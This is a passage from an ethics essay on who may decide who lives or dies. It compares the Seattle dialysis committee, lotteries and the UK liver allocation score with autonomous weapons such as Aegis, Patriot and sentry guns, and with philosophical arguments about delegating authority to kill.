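Seattle's critics disagreed about what should have replaced the committee's judgments. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher thought that comparing people was right but needed a better system. In *The Allocation of Exotic Medical Lifesaving Therapy* (1969), he proposed first screening patients on criteria such as a reasonable prospect of success. Those who passed would then be compared on their likelihood of benefiting, their life expectancy, their family responsibilities, and their past and likely future contributions to society. Rescher argued that society is investing a scarce resource and may consider the return it can expect. Once the comparison had cut the group to slightly more people than there were places, and no large differences remained, he thought the final choice should be random.

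James Childress, a religious ethicist, replied in *Who Shall Live When Not All Can Live?* (1970) that once doctors have decided who is medically suitable, patients should be selected at random, by either a lottery or a queue. He argued that ranking people by social worth reduces them to their jobs and family roles, while giving them an equal chance respects them as equals. Patients could also trust their doctors more if nothing they said about their lives could count against them, and those who lost a draw would not be told that other people were worth more. He allowed rare exceptions for someone a whole community depended on in an emergency.

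The Seattle interviews give Childress some support. The lawyer believed in principle that a person's contribution to society should decide, but was not sure that a great symphony would outweigh the needs of a woman with six children. The labour leader did not care about a man's job, education or wealth and looked for willpower and religion. Committee members who share no scale of worth can still vote, but the outcome then depends on who the members are. Rescher could answer that this is a reason to agree on a scale before considering any candidates.

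Choosing by chance can save fewer lives, however. Suppose that two suitable patients compete for one place, that both will die without it, and that treatment would save one with a probability of 80% and the other with a probability of 40%. Giving the place to the likelier survivor saves 0.8 lives on average. A coin toss saves 0.6, or about 20 fewer lives over 100 such pairs. A weighted lottery that gives the likelier survivor two chances in three saves about 0.67. Childress could avoid much of the loss by setting a stricter standard of medical suitability, but then the standard, rather than chance, would determine who is treated.

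### Whether a lottery avoids playing God

At its first meeting, the Seattle committee seriously discussed drawing straws to choose patients. The surgeon, who almost voted for the idea, described it as a way for the members to make things easy on themselves.

Drawing lots has a religious history that makes it look like the opposite of playing God. Augustine wrote in *On Christian Doctrine* that if you can help only one of two people, and neither has the greater need or the closer tie to you, nothing is fairer than a lot. In 1842 an American court tried Holmes, a sailor who had helped throw passengers out of an overloaded lifeboat. The judge told the jury that people in such a position should draw lots, which he called the fairest method and "in some sort, as an appeal to God". On this view, a lottery leaves the decision to God. But by Hume's argument about providence, a straw obeys the same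 general laws as everything else, so if God governs the draw, he also governs the committee's vote.

Even without the theology, a lottery means that nobody picks the person who dies. In Dworkin's terms, it turns a choice back into chance. But people still decide whether to hold it, how many will win and who may enter. The first candidate whom the Seattle committee turned down was a doctor's wife from a neighbouring state. The committee rejected her under its residence rule before comparing any candidates, so a lottery with the same rule would not have helped her. A queue is even less neutral, because a patient's place in it depends on how early a doctor diagnosed the illness and sent the papers.

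A lottery therefore hides a choice only when people talk as if the draw had settled everything. If the organisers publish the entry rules and defend them, nothing is hidden, and the losers don't have to be told they were worth less. A lottery is also an abdication if it replaces a judgment worth making. The banker asked what the committee would do with two men who had the same job, the same income and the same number of children. Drawing lots between them would not be an abdication, but it is harder to defend drawing lots between a patient who will probably recover and one who probably won't.

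### The British liver score

About 700 people in Britain were waiting for a liver when BBC News published *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants*, and 69 had died waiting in the previous year. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, by Allen, Taylor and colleagues, explains that before 2018 livers went to transplant centres by region, and each centre chose among its own patients by estimated need. The national scheme that replaced this offers most livers donated after brain-stem death to named patients anywhere in the country.

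Under NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), the most urgent cases and a few special groups come first. For most of the remaining adults, the formula begins with a computerised lottery between two groups of patients. The computer has a 90% chance of choosing patients with chronic liver disease or liver cancer, whom it ranks by score, and a 10% chance of choosing patients with certain rarer problems, whom it ranks by waiting time.

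The score is called the Transplant Benefit Score:

Score = expected survival with this liver − expected survival without a transplant

The calculation uses 16 facts about the patient, including age, type of disease, several blood tests, whether the kidneys need support and, for cancer patients, the number and size of the tumours. It also uses six facts about the donor, including age, cause of death and diabetes. The patient with the highest score gets the offer, and the surgeon then has 45 minutes to accept or decline it.

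Both figures in the subtraction cover only the next five years. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues report in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that the developers chose this period because longer records were not readily available. The paper also reports that expected survival with a transplant is about 4.5 of those five years for most groups of patients. The other figures in this comparison of two patients are invented.

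| | Patient A, aged 62 | Patient B, aged 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Years alive out of the next five, with the liver | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Years alive out of the next five, without it | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| **Score** | **3.0** | **1.5** |
| Total years left, with the liver | 14 | 38 |
| Total years left, without it | 2 | 6 |
| **Total years gained** | **12** | **32** |

Patient A gets the liver, although B would gain 20 more years from it. Narayanan and colleagues point out that the figure for survival with a transplant is nearly the same for everyone, so the score mostly measures how soon a patient would die without one.

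There is a reasonable case for treating A first, because B is more likely to be alive when the next liver arrives, and both may be saved. This argument fails if people like A keep joining the list and B never reaches the top. The surgeon Nigel Heaton told BBC News that younger patients deteriorate while they wait, which makes a successful transplant less likely.

### The disadvantage to younger patients

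Younger adults waited longer even before the score existed. Patients aged 26 to 39 spent an average of 172 days on the list, about 40 more than patients over 60. BBC News found that under the new scheme the gap between younger patients and the over-60s had grown to 156 days. A 2024 study by Attia and colleagues in *The Lancet Healthy Longevity*, quoted in PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), found that the formula predicts more benefit from a transplant for older patients. Some older patients who were not ill enough to qualify for the list would have outscored many younger people with severe disease.

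A patient group had warned of this in 2015, three years before the scheme began. Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis, learned of the score by accident after joining the list. According to Narayanan and colleagues, she found that doctors could not override it and she could not appeal, and when she asked the health service how it worked, staff repeatedly told her she would not understand.

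The scheme met some of its designers' aims. Deaths on the list fell in its first two years, and death rates became more equal across age groups. But the improvement has not been steady. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* shows that the share of patients who died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list has varied by year from 6% to 12% under the scheme, compared with 10% to 11% before it.

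The first version of the score predicted that patients with cancer would live longer without a transplant than similar patients who had no cancer, so they rarely got a liver through it. NHS Blood and Transplant addressed that fault in an October 2022 update but left the five-year limit in place.

In April 2025 seven patient charities asked for an independent check of the formula and a review of the weight it gives to age. An official review took a similar position. According to PSC Support's *NLOS* response, the draft recommended basing the score on need, not using age without adjustment, providing a tool for calculating scores and creating a right of appeal. In December 2025 the transplant service's medical director announced that the review was complete and implementation would follow (Manas 2025, *Medical Director Bulletin*). The bulletin named Ian Rowe, a co-author of the 2024 study,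 as one of the review's two leaders.

These complaints mostly fit the practical reading, because a better formula would resolve them. The charities did not ask for a committee to replace the formula. Meredith's treatment comes closer to the respect-based reading, because a person can be owed an explanation even when the ranking is correct.

### Who held which authority

| Method | Position authority | Selection authority |
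|---|---|---|
| Committee | The medical society and funders, and the members when they made entry rules | The seven members |
| Lottery | Whoever sets the number of places and the entry rules | Nobody |
| Formula | NHS Blood and Transplant, on clinicians' advice | The formula, within its designers' rules; a surgeon may decline |

Position authority is harder to locate here than in an army, because no one orders that patients should die. Seattle was mainly short of money. Treatment cost $15,000 a year for each patient, and the banker said that Congress could pay for everyone if it wanted to. Those who could have bought more machines had more control over how many patients died than the committee did. In Britain, the authority lies mainly in making the rules, because money alone cannot produce donated livers. The British Liver Trust says that senior staff at NHS Blood and Transplant make the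 final decisions about the scheme. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Terms of Reference for Organ Specific Advisory Groups* gives each transplant unit one vote on the group that advises these staff, and gives one vote to a representative for child patients.

It is debatable whether the formula selects anyone. Once the computer has picked a list, the same data always produce the same ranking, so the designers arguably made every selection in advance, without knowing whom they were selecting. They did not intend to put people like Meredith at the back, but their five-year limit had that effect. The surgeon's role is also limited. A surgeon can refuse a liver on a patient's behalf but cannot give it to a different patient, because a named offer applies only to the person named.

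### How far the comparison with weapons goes

The doctor who persuaded Darrah to serve relied on the difference between killing people and failing to rescue them. Kidney disease killed the patients whom the committee turned away, and they would have died even if the committee had never met, whereas a weapon's target would usually have lived if nobody had fired. Some method of selecting patients is also unavoidable, because a scarce treatment that nobody allocates goes unused and everyone who needs it dies, while a commander can often decline to attack.

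The two groups also differ in what others may do to them. The patients had not lost any right by being ill, and needing the machine gave none of them a better claim to it than the others had. On the usual view, soldiers are liable to be killed, but a civilian hit by mistake is not. The civilian has a right not to be attacked, whereas no patient had a right to a particular liver. So even if a formula may decide who gets a liver, it does not follow that one may decide who is killed. Similarly, the fairness of a lottery for treatment does not settle whether randomness is acceptable in killing.

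The line is less clear in one case that Alexander raised. A patient who has been doing well on dialysis has a stroke or develops cancer, and a healthier candidate is waiting. Taking the first patient off the machine would free a place but also end a life that the treatment was sustaining. Many people would find that much harder to accept than refusing a newcomer, even if the same number of people survived.

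The liver score somewhat weakens one form of the objection to autonomous weapons, which holds that a machine always wrongs people by choosing among them when their lives are at stake. If that were true, the score would wrong everyone on the British waiting list, including those who got a liver. Someone who accepts the score but rejects the weapons has to object to the killing, or to the failure to do what a person must do before killing someone, rather than to the sorting alone.

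## Missile defences, mines and drones that pick their own targets

For decades, armed forces have let machines select targets to kill. Most of these weapons are simpler than the robots critics have in mind, but they divide the work in much the same way, with people permitting the killing and a device at least partly determining who or what it hits.

### What people set before the weapon fires

Many American warships defend themselves against aircraft and missiles with a system called Aegis, whose radar tracks everything in the sky around the ship. The captain and crew enter rules in advance that define a threat by features such as its speed, height, direction and reply to an electronic challenge. In the most automatic mode, the system fires at anything that fits the rules unless someone stops it. This mode is for attacks by many fast missiles at once, when a person couldn't approve each shot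 in time. The captain exercises position authority by approving the rules and turning the mode on, and the machine applies the rules to particular objects. Most of those objects would be missiles, but an aircraft with people aboard can fit the rules too.

People decide less in advance with a landmine, although the device is far simpler. A designer sets how much pressure triggers it, and a soldier chooses where to bury it. It then kills whoever steps on it, and the soldier doesn't know who that will be, or when. An anti-tank mine is a little more selective, because a person's weight will not normally set it off.

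An Israeli drone called the Harpy comes closer to what critics fear. Its crew programs a search area and the kinds of radar signal to look for, then launches it. The Harpy circles over the area, sometimes for hours, and dives into a radar when it detects a signal on its list. The crew does not need to know where the radars are, or whether there are any. The Harpy cannot detect whether a radar stands in an empty field or next to a clinic, so the crew has to find that out before launch.

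Newer drones can recognise targets with cameras. Heller wrote in 2023 that Russia's Lancet and Ukraine's Punisher could attack without human intervention, but that it was unclear whether either side had used them that way, because a person normally supervised the mission.

Anyone who objects to all machine selection therefore has to condemn weapons that navies and armies have long used. That is a possible position, since long use doesn't make a practice right. Most states have banned anti-personnel mines by treaty since 1997, mainly because the mines keep killing civilians after wars end. MacIntosh thinks the mistake is laying mines with no plan for switching them off, and would accept mines that decayed into something harmless.

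This practical complaint also concerns authority. A commander's authority to have enemy soldiers killed ends with the war, so when a mine kills a farmer ten years later, nobody holds position authority over that death. In this respect a landmine is worse than a Harpy drone, whose flight ends within hours, so an objector who worries about drones has good reason to worry about mines too.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

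Patriot is an American ground-based system for shooting down missiles and aircraft. According to MIT Technology Review, its computers classify whatever the radar detects and show the operators the result as icons on a screen. It also sends coded signals that prompt friendly aircraft to identify themselves.

American Patriot units fired on nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and two allied aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a US Army Research Laboratory report. Three airmen died after the system classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, the kind that homes in on radars, and a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

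The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710*. Caplin (2004), then a British defence minister, told Parliament that the Patriot battery had misidentified the aircraft while following its rules for self-defence, and that there was no single cause. The Tornado's identification equipment had failed. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that investigators suspected a power failure, which the crew would not have noticed because the equipment seemed to be working. The British report also attributed the loss to Patriot's criteria for classifying targets, its rules of engagement, its firing doctrine and the training of its crews. It described the battery as operating in "autonomous mode", but this term referred to the battery's communications, and the operators fired the missile.

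The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found in *Patriot System Performance* that the identification signals had worked very badly, as they had in many exercises. Patriot batteries also had poor links with other units. The system ran largely automatically, and the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. That approach would suit a heavy missile attack, but in this war the nine Iraqi missiles flew among some 41,000 coalition flights.

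Hawley blames the errors more on the designers, trainers and commanders than on the operators, who did what the Army had taught them. Tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but developers never fully fixed the fault and the crews' training didn't cover it. The units' culture emphasised "trusting the system without question". The Army's board of inquiry called Patriot "too lethal to be placed in the hands of crews" with such limited training.

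All of this supports the practical reading. The Defense Science Board wanted better identification equipment and more operator control, and Hawley wanted better-trained crews who would make the final decision to fire. Neither suggests that it is wrong for a computer to classify aircraft. But an accident investigation is unlikely to raise that question, so the omission is only weak evidence against the other readings.

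The shootings also show that the equal-performance test is harder to apply than it looks. Two of the 11 targets were wrong, an error rate of 18%, which Hawley calls unacceptable. Measured against all 41,000 flights, the same two errors give a rate of about one in 20,000. Both rates are correct, so a comparison with human gunners would depend on which one people used.

People made similar mistakes. In the same war an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery, believing it was an enemy missile site. In 1988 the crew of an Aegis cruiser, the USS Vincennes, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The Navy's investigation found that the ship's equipment had correctly shown the airliner climbing, but crew members had reported that it was descending.

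The Tornado still poses a problem for one of MacIntosh's examples. He imagines an autonomous weapon that defends an aircraft carrier by shooting at any object on radar that does not identify itself as civilian, giving priority to those that are large, fast and close. He says that nothing needs to be above a carrier and that "anything there is an enemy". But a friendly pilot with a broken transponder could be there, and the weapon could not distinguish that plane from an enemy's.

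### Whether a machine can usurp anything

The Patriot's operators thought they were shooting at a missile, so nobody decided that the Tornado's crew should die. Heller, a professor of international law, argues that weapons do not decide anything either, because they only carry out targeting rules that people wrote beforehand. One such rule might be to fire if a camera image matches a picture in the database with a probability above 95%, and otherwise to keep searching. Because the rule is general, nobody can list every target the weapon will pick, and this makes the weapon seem to have a will of its own. But Heller says that when the weapon kills, the people who determined what kinds of target it would attack have decided to kill.

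If he is right, an autonomous weapon cannot usurp an authority any more than Augustine's sword could. The objector can still complain that no person chose the particular victim. The Red Cross has made this point, saying that someone who switches on an autonomous weapon doesn't know exactly which vehicle it will hit, where or when, and so arguably does not intend any specific attack.

Heller replies that the same is true of much older weapons and tactics. The Mark 46 torpedo, which entered service in the early 1960s, seeks out any submarine within its range. During the Cold War, the CAPTOR mine lay in deep water, distinguished Soviet submarines from friendly ones by sound, and automatically fired a torpedo at any Soviet one that came close enough. Soldiers firing a barrage aim at an area rather than at anyone in it.

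He gives a similar answer to the secular argument that a killer must be able to suffer or must risk his own life. Few soldiers in a firefight reflect on what it means to take a life, because most want to survive. If killing were permissible only for people who put themselves in danger, high-altitude bombing and sniping would also be wrong.

These comparisons are effective against someone who accepts barrage fire and rejects autonomous weapons, but less so against someone willing to reconsider barrage fire.

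Elke Schwarz and Neil Renic, who both work on the ethics of war, replied to Heller in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*. They agree that machines do not decide as people do, and say that critics never needed to suppose that machines have free will. They object that the machine takes over a role that used to rest on human judgment. Soldiers who fire into a wood to make the enemy reveal himself don't know whom they will hit, but they understand what it is to kill a person. Schwarz and Renic also doubt that a torpedo is a fair comparison, because the weapons that most concern critics will identify targets from a much broader set of parameters and with much more autonomy.

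Hawley's history of Patriot gives their main point some support. Over 25 years, as engineers added more automation, the crew's job gradually changed from operating the weapon to supervising it, but nobody redesigned the training or procedures to match. This change in the crew's role would matter even if the computer decided nothing.

Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, responded with what amounts to the equal-performance test, asking what moral objection would remain if autonomous weapons one day obeyed the laws of war better than soldiers do. He expects this to happen fairly soon in the air and at sea, but perhaps never in dense cities. He says he will join the campaign against the weapons if it never happens at all. He complains that his critics won't say whether they reject comparing machines with people or merely expect machines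 to do worse.

That complaint is fair. Schwarz and Renic call the side-by-side comparison unproductive, but they also argue at length that real weapons will perform badly, a dispute that better evidence could settle. They point out, for instance, that some of Heller's evidence for machine accuracy came from company publicity, including a promotional video for a scanner meant to find hidden weapons in shopping malls and hotels.

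Heller goes too far, however, when he counts it against Schwarz and Renic that their position, unlike his, is not falsifiable. The view that a person who understands killing must make the decision to kill is not a prediction about casualties, so casualty figures could not refute it, just as crime statistics could not refute the claim that it is wrong to punish the innocent. Schwarz and Renic do need to explain why we should accept extra deaths for the sake of human judgment, and they say little about that.

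### Weapons that extend a human will

If the machine decides nothing, how much control does a person keep after letting it go? Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, answers with the example of a thermostat. A person sets it to 72°F, and it adjusts the heating without further instructions. The room stays at 72°F because the person wanted it to. Suppose a cleverer thermostat detects the owner's thick sweater and cools the room while a colleague who must avoid the cold is visiting. The owner still controlled the thermostat but forgot about the colleague.

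Wood calls such a machine "will-extending". The people who deploy the weapon control it by setting its rules, even if nobody watches it fire. They can limit its range and explosive power, the place and time of the attack, and the evidence it needs before it strikes. Wood imagines an anti-tank weapon that can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers or heavy farm machinery. A careful commander might keep it away from farmland, or use it only at night when farmers are in bed. Wood argues that requiring human control over every attack would prohibit anti-missile systems that few people object to.

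The opposite is a "will-offloading" system, whose users defer to its recommendations and stop making real choices. This distinction does not match the usual ranking of weapons by whether a human is in the loop. The Patriot operators who fired at the Tornado were in the loop, but they relied on the computer's classification. A Harpy's crew is out of the loop after launch, but may have thought carefully about everything the drone could hit. Wood insists that the people in charge must know a weapon well enough to foresee roughly what it will do. By that standard, operators who had never heard about Patriot's known faults had little control over it.

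Wood's account works best when a commander wants every armoured vehicle in an area destroyed, because each hit then carries out the order. It works less well for the commander in section 1, who had no preference about which three of the twelve vehicles the weapon hit.

Wood could reply that a soldier controls a grenade without knowing where each fragment will go, and that which of the twelve vehicles the weapon hits may likewise be a matter of chance. That seems right if the weapon hits the first three it finds. But suppose its software is designed to favour slow vehicles because they are easier to hit. Damaged vehicles tend to be slow, so the weapon will tend to kill crews who are trying to leave the battle. Someone's design choice produced that pattern, and the commander may know nothing about it. The weapon would extend the commander's will only if the commander knew of its selection criteria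 and accepted them.

### When reconsidering makes things worse

Critics such as Mary Ellen O'Connell want a person to reconsider just before a weapon kills. MacIntosh defends "fire and forget" weapons by arguing that a chance to reconsider can do harm. A commander may understand the situation best at the moment of launch, and later face confusion or a temptation they should resist. Recalling a weapon requires a radio link, which an enemy might take over. Some threats deter an enemy only if nobody can withdraw them.

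He also describes a group of drone operators who attack one target together, like a firing squad, so that none of them knows who killed it. If they could follow and recall their drones, each might call his own back when he realised it would be the fatal one, and the target would survive.

MacIntosh allows for some changes of mind. A commander has a reason to stop an attack if he learns that it will kill many more people than expected, but not if he merely feels the horror he foresaw when he gave the order.

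Whether being able to recall a weapon saves lives overall depends on how many justified attacks operators call off along with the mistaken ones. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 90 launches out of 100 are justified and each saves three lives on balance, while the other 10 are mistakes that each lose five lives. If no launch can be recalled, they save 270 lives and lose 50, a gain of 220. Now suppose that operators can recall the weapons. They stop eight of the ten mistakes, but they also lose their nerve and call off 20 of the justified attacks. The gain falls to 200. If they had called off only ten justified attacks, it would have risen to 230.

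So the case against reconsidering depends on how well people reconsider, which armies could try to measure. This argument addresses the practical reading of the objection. An objector might also refuse to add up lives this way, because the people killed by the mistakes may be civilians with a right not to be attacked.

MacIntosh considers an objection he draws from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum. Someone about to kill may find that he cannot face it, and learn from this that justice calls for mercy. An autonomous weapon would remove this chance to learn. MacIntosh answers that people learn nothing new from many killings, and that they can learn afterwards by studying film of the attack or talking to witnesses and relatives. Learning afterwards might improve the next decision, but it cannot save the person whom mercy would have spared.

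### From a subordinate to a machine

MacIntosh's main precedent for letting a machine choose who dies is the commander who leaves that choice to subordinates. He thinks this is right partly because it spreads the burden on people's consciences, since a commander who repeatedly had to order deaths and also choose every victim would wear out. A machine could choose without suffering moral harm. A post on the Blog of the APA similarly argues that once autonomous weapons obey the laws of war as well as human-operated ones do on average, states have a duty to use them to spare soldiers psychological and moral risk.

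MacIntosh accepts that delegation has limits. Commanders remain to blame if they knowingly give authority to someone likely to commit an atrocity or to a highly unpredictable machine.

A corporal is a suitable person to choose targets partly because he is close enough to the fighting to see what is going on, and a machine may share that advantage. But the corporal can also refuse a plainly unjust order, as Aquinas required of the executioner, and can notice when an order no longer serves its purpose. Engineers can imitate some of this, for example by building a weapon that breaks off its attack when it detects a red cross or when its confidence falls too low. But the weapon would stop only for reasons that somebody had thought of, while the corporal might respond to something nobody had predicted.

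Soldiers do not always refuse when they should. The practical reading compares how often soldiers and machines stop when they should, and a machine could do so more often. On the other readings, the ability to refuse may be part of what makes someone fit to hold authority over life and death, and stopping more often would not make up for lacking it.

The precedent also has a gap. It shows that the commander need not know who will die, but not that nobody needs to, because in MacIntosh's example the subordinate still chooses who dies. For a case in which no human chooses, he needs his other comparison, between throwing a grenade into a room and placing each fragment in someone's body by hand. He extends this to enemies spread over an open area too wide for a grenade, where a machine could attack whichever of them it came across. He writes, "Robots can randomize and so democratize violence".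 The only questionable decision left is the one to send the machine.

The grenade example shows that a killing can be permissible even if nobody picked the victims. But the thrower has to know that everyone in the room is liable to be killed, and because the fuse burns for only a few seconds, what the thrower knew will usually still be true when the grenade explodes. A machine that searches for targets across open ground for an hour may reach someone who has surrendered in the meantime. MacIntosh is right that a weapon that strikes within seconds differs only in degree from one that strikes years later, but the commander's knowledge gradually goes out of date, and at some point it is too old to justify a killing.

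MacIntosh also praises autonomous weapons in the same chapter for their precision. A weapon could be both precise and random if it accurately identified who is liable to be killed and then chose at random among them. An engineer could try to build such a weapon, but it would have to recognise who has surrendered, which a grenade cannot do.

### Who may start the fighting

So far, people have authorised killing before the weapon acts. Phillips describes a system for which nobody has made that decision. A state builds it in peacetime to watch for threats from armed groups abroad and gives it no particular objective. The system combines several pieces of intelligence, finds that an attack is imminent and that diplomacy cannot prevent it, and strikes first. It captures or kills only people who are liable to such treatment. The government may learn of the strike, but too late to change anything.

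Phillips makes this an ideal case, in which the threat is real and the machine makes no mistakes, and then asks, "Who went to war here?" Just war theory traditionally requires a proper authority, usually a state that represents its citizens, to decide to go to war. If nobody in the government chose this conflict, it is hard to see how the state decided to enter it.

The obvious reply is that the state authorised the machine in advance. Phillips doubts that defenders like MacIntosh can use this reply, because they want machines that enforce the law impartially, and such machines would act in the name of justice rather than carry out a nation's political will. These defenders could instead drop the requirement of proper authority and argue that if a war is just in every other way, it may not matter who starts it. Phillips takes this argument seriously and finds it hard to imagine that a competent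 machine free of human influence would have started the Iraq War.

People who want to keep the requirement can point to the value of a veto. If a state's citizens reject its war, that is a sign that the war is unjust. The same is true if the people the war is supposed to help reject it, as the Kuwaitis might have done in 1991. A machine that strikes before anyone hears of the danger gives neither group a chance to object. Phillips concludes that such a system could not meet the present restrictions on starting a war, but leaves open whether the restrictions should change.

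Put like this, the veto is a safeguard against unjust wars, and a machine that reliably started only just ones would make it less necessary. A stronger version of the objection is that citizens are entitled to a say before their country goes to war, even if they would have agreed. That version passes the equal-performance test, but it implies that the machine would also wrong people on its own side. A parliament could partly answer it by passing a law to authorise the system, which would give citizens a say in the policy, though not in any particular war.

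It is less clear whether the objection applies to existing weapons. An Aegis ship in automatic mode could also start a conflict by shooting down a foreign aircraft in peacetime. But its captain has decided in advance to fire if something approaches in a certain way, and radar can detect whether that happens. The "doomsday machine" that MacIntosh discusses, which would automatically retaliate against a nuclear attack, is similar. The result would be far worse, but a government would have decided in advance to retaliate.

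Phillips's machine has to judge whether a threat is credible and imminent, and whether diplomacy could still work. A government must answer these questions when it decides whether to go to war, so a state that leaves them to a machine has given it position authority as well as selection authority. How much authority the state gives away depends largely on how vague the condition for striking is. An order to strike whenever a threat is imminent leaves far more to the machine than an order to shoot down anything that comes within ten miles of the ship at twice the speed of sound.

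## A soldier killed by an automatic sentry gun

A sentry gun makes a much simpler decision than a machine that could start a war. It monitors a strip of ground and shoots people who come too close. This simplicity makes it a good test of the respect-based reading, because we can describe a case in which almost nothing has gone wrong except what that reading objects to.

Suppose two countries are at war. One night an armed enemy soldier, who volunteered for the army, walks towards a guard post. A gun at the post plays a warning, the soldier keeps coming, and the gun shoots him dead. There are no civilians for miles, a human sentry would have fired at the same moment, and the officer who switched on the gun accepts responsibility for the death. The officer had decided that the gun would kill anyone who approached without surrendering, but no person picked this soldier or pulled a trigger. On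 the usual view of war, the soldier was liable to be killed. If his death still wronged him, that must be at least partly because no person shot him.

### What the SGR-A1 could do

South Korea has built a gun much like this one. The New York Sun's *Armed Robots May Patrol Korean Border* reports that the government unveiled an armed guard robot for the border with North Korea, which the Commerce Ministry said could sound an alarm and fire a machine gun or rubber bullets. Samsung's version, the SGR-A1, uses cameras and heat and motion detectors to spot people up to two miles away by day and one mile by night. *The South Korean Sentry* (Velez-Green, 2015) adds that it can issue a spoken warning, recognise someone who drops a weapon and raises their hands, and hit targets 800 metres away.

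Sources disagree about whether the gun can fire without a person's permission. Velez-Green cites several reports that it can, and that a supervisor can only switch it off. He also quotes the head of Samsung's design team, who said in 2007 that the final decision to shoot "should be made by a human, not the robot", and infers that the robot must be able to make that decision. This is weak evidence, since an engineer might say the same of a gun that cannot fire on its own. Samsung denied in 2007 and again in 2010 that the gun could fire automatically. Velez-Green accepts that outsiders can't be sure, but notes that after the bad press about killer robots, neither Samsung nor South Korea could easily have admitted to such a feature.

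Other accounts support Samsung. Human Rights Watch (2012), which campaigns against autonomous weapons, called the gun a "precursor" to one and said it fires if a human gives the command. According to *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017), a survey by the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI, the SGR-A1 reportedly could only alert an operator, who would speak to the intruder and then decide whether to shoot.

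It is also unclear where the gun has been used. Military Periscope's *Armed Combat Robots Tested On DMZ* (2010) relayed a Korean news agency's report that the army was testing armed robots at a guard post on the southern side of the demilitarised zone (DMZ), the buffer strip between the two Koreas. SIPRI says that the army never fielded the gun in the zone because the 1953 armistice bans weapons there. It says the army tried the gun in Iraq and Afghanistan and had retired it by 2017. Both accounts could be true if the guard post was just outside the zone, or if SIPRI did not count a trial as fielding the gun.

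The evidence is clearer for another South Korean gun, the Super aEgis II, which its maker, DODAAM, finished in 2010. SIPRI reports that DODAAM designed it to do everything by itself, from detecting a person to firing. Prospective buyers worried about mistakes, so the company added settings that require a person to enter a password and fire, or that let a supervisor intervene. The fully automatic setting remained, but DODAAM said that all its customers had chosen the setting that requires a person to fire. The technology for the imaginary shooting described above has therefore existed for more than a decade.

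South Korea is still interested in using robots on the border. In October 2026 the army's chief of staff proposed sending robots and drones on dangerous missions in the DMZ, after a North Korean landmine injured three soldiers there. *Army chief proposes deploying robots in DMZ in talks with Brunson* (Bahk, 2026) reports that officials were still studying how to do this safely, since a robot might stray across the border.

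### The martial contract

To explain what could be wrong with the soldier's death, Skerker and colleagues begin by asking why soldiers may kill each other at all. Their answer depends on the difference between a claim-right, which puts a duty on other people, and a liberty-right, which is a permission. Everyone starts with a claim-right not to be killed, so nobody has permission to kill them. Soldiers on each side give up part of that claim-right, and their enemies gain a permission. The paper calls this arrangement the martial contract. Set out in steps, the argument is:

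1. A soldier who volunteers gives up the right not to be targeted by enemy soldiers who obey the rules of war, and gains permission to target them in return.
2. Only a being that can have duties can receive such a permission.
3. To have duties, a being must be able to understand moral reasons, including the value of a human life.
4. No machine can understand the value of a human life.
5. So soldiers have not given machines permission to target them, and could not do so.
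6. A soldier's own permission to kill does not include permission to hand the task to something that could not receive that permission.

Conclusion: an officer who sends a machine to kill an enemy soldier violates a right that the soldier still has, and so disrespects him.

Soldiers don't actually sign this contract. Skerker and colleagues say only that we can model them as accepting it, because everyone has a duty to support just institutions, including those of other countries. A tourist cannot fairly complain when foreign police stop her under fair rules, since she owes it to the people they protect to let the police do their job. In the same way, a soldier owes it to foreign citizens to let their army defend them. Both armies get the same permission because no world authority can settle which side's cause is just. Both benefit from the limits on that permission, such as the ban on causing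 needless suffering.

The soldier gives particular people permission to kill him on particular terms, so that permission can exclude a machine. If he simply waived his right to life, anybody would be allowed to kill him, including a terrorist or a passing civilian.

According to step 2 of the paper's argument, whoever holds a permission to harm someone must be able to judge whether to use it. For example, a landlord who may evict a tenant for unpaid rent can decide to wait because the tenant has fallen seriously ill. Small children and dogs cannot make such judgments, so nobody gives them such permissions.

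The defence of step 4 is that people learn what a life is worth from having one. They know they will die, and they have chosen some projects over others, worked at them and sometimes failed. From this they can see that another person's life matters to that person in the same way. A machine might follow the laws of war perfectly and record everything it did, but it could not fear death or care what became of it. Skerker and colleagues think it would be in a worse position than a sociopath, who at least values his own life.

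Two everyday comparisons support step 6. A client who lets an accountant see her financial papers has not agreed to let the accountant send them to another firm, and an executive cannot hand a business negotiation to his seven-year-old daughter.

If all this is right, a volunteer wounded by a human enemy has no reason to resent the person who shot him. But if a sentry gun gave him the same wound, he can reasonably resent the officer who deployed it. The difference is that a human sentry could have thought about the value of life before firing, even if he didn't.

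Skerker and colleagues accept that an army would also wrong its enemies by sending sadistic sociopaths against them. Real armies probably include a few people who cannot feel how serious it is to kill someone. Strangely, whether a soldier's death wrongs him could then depend on a fact about the shooter's mind that nobody on the battlefield can see. This does not refute the argument, because a wrong can depend on a hidden fact. A patient has a complaint against an impostor who poses as a surgeon, even if the impostor operates perfectly and nobody in the room suspects anything.

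### Usurpation without God

The argument is structured much like the religious one in section 2. In both, someone lends their authority over a life on certain terms, and the borrower then passes that authority to something the lender never approved. An atheist can accept every step of this version, because in the martial contract the authority belongs to the soldier whom the gun kills, rather than to God as in Aquinas.

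The martial contract also improves on the version of the objection that puts the citizens in God's place, because a parliament could answer that version by voting to allow the weapons. Under the martial contract, the enemy has not given permission, and a vote in another country cannot give it on the enemy's behalf.

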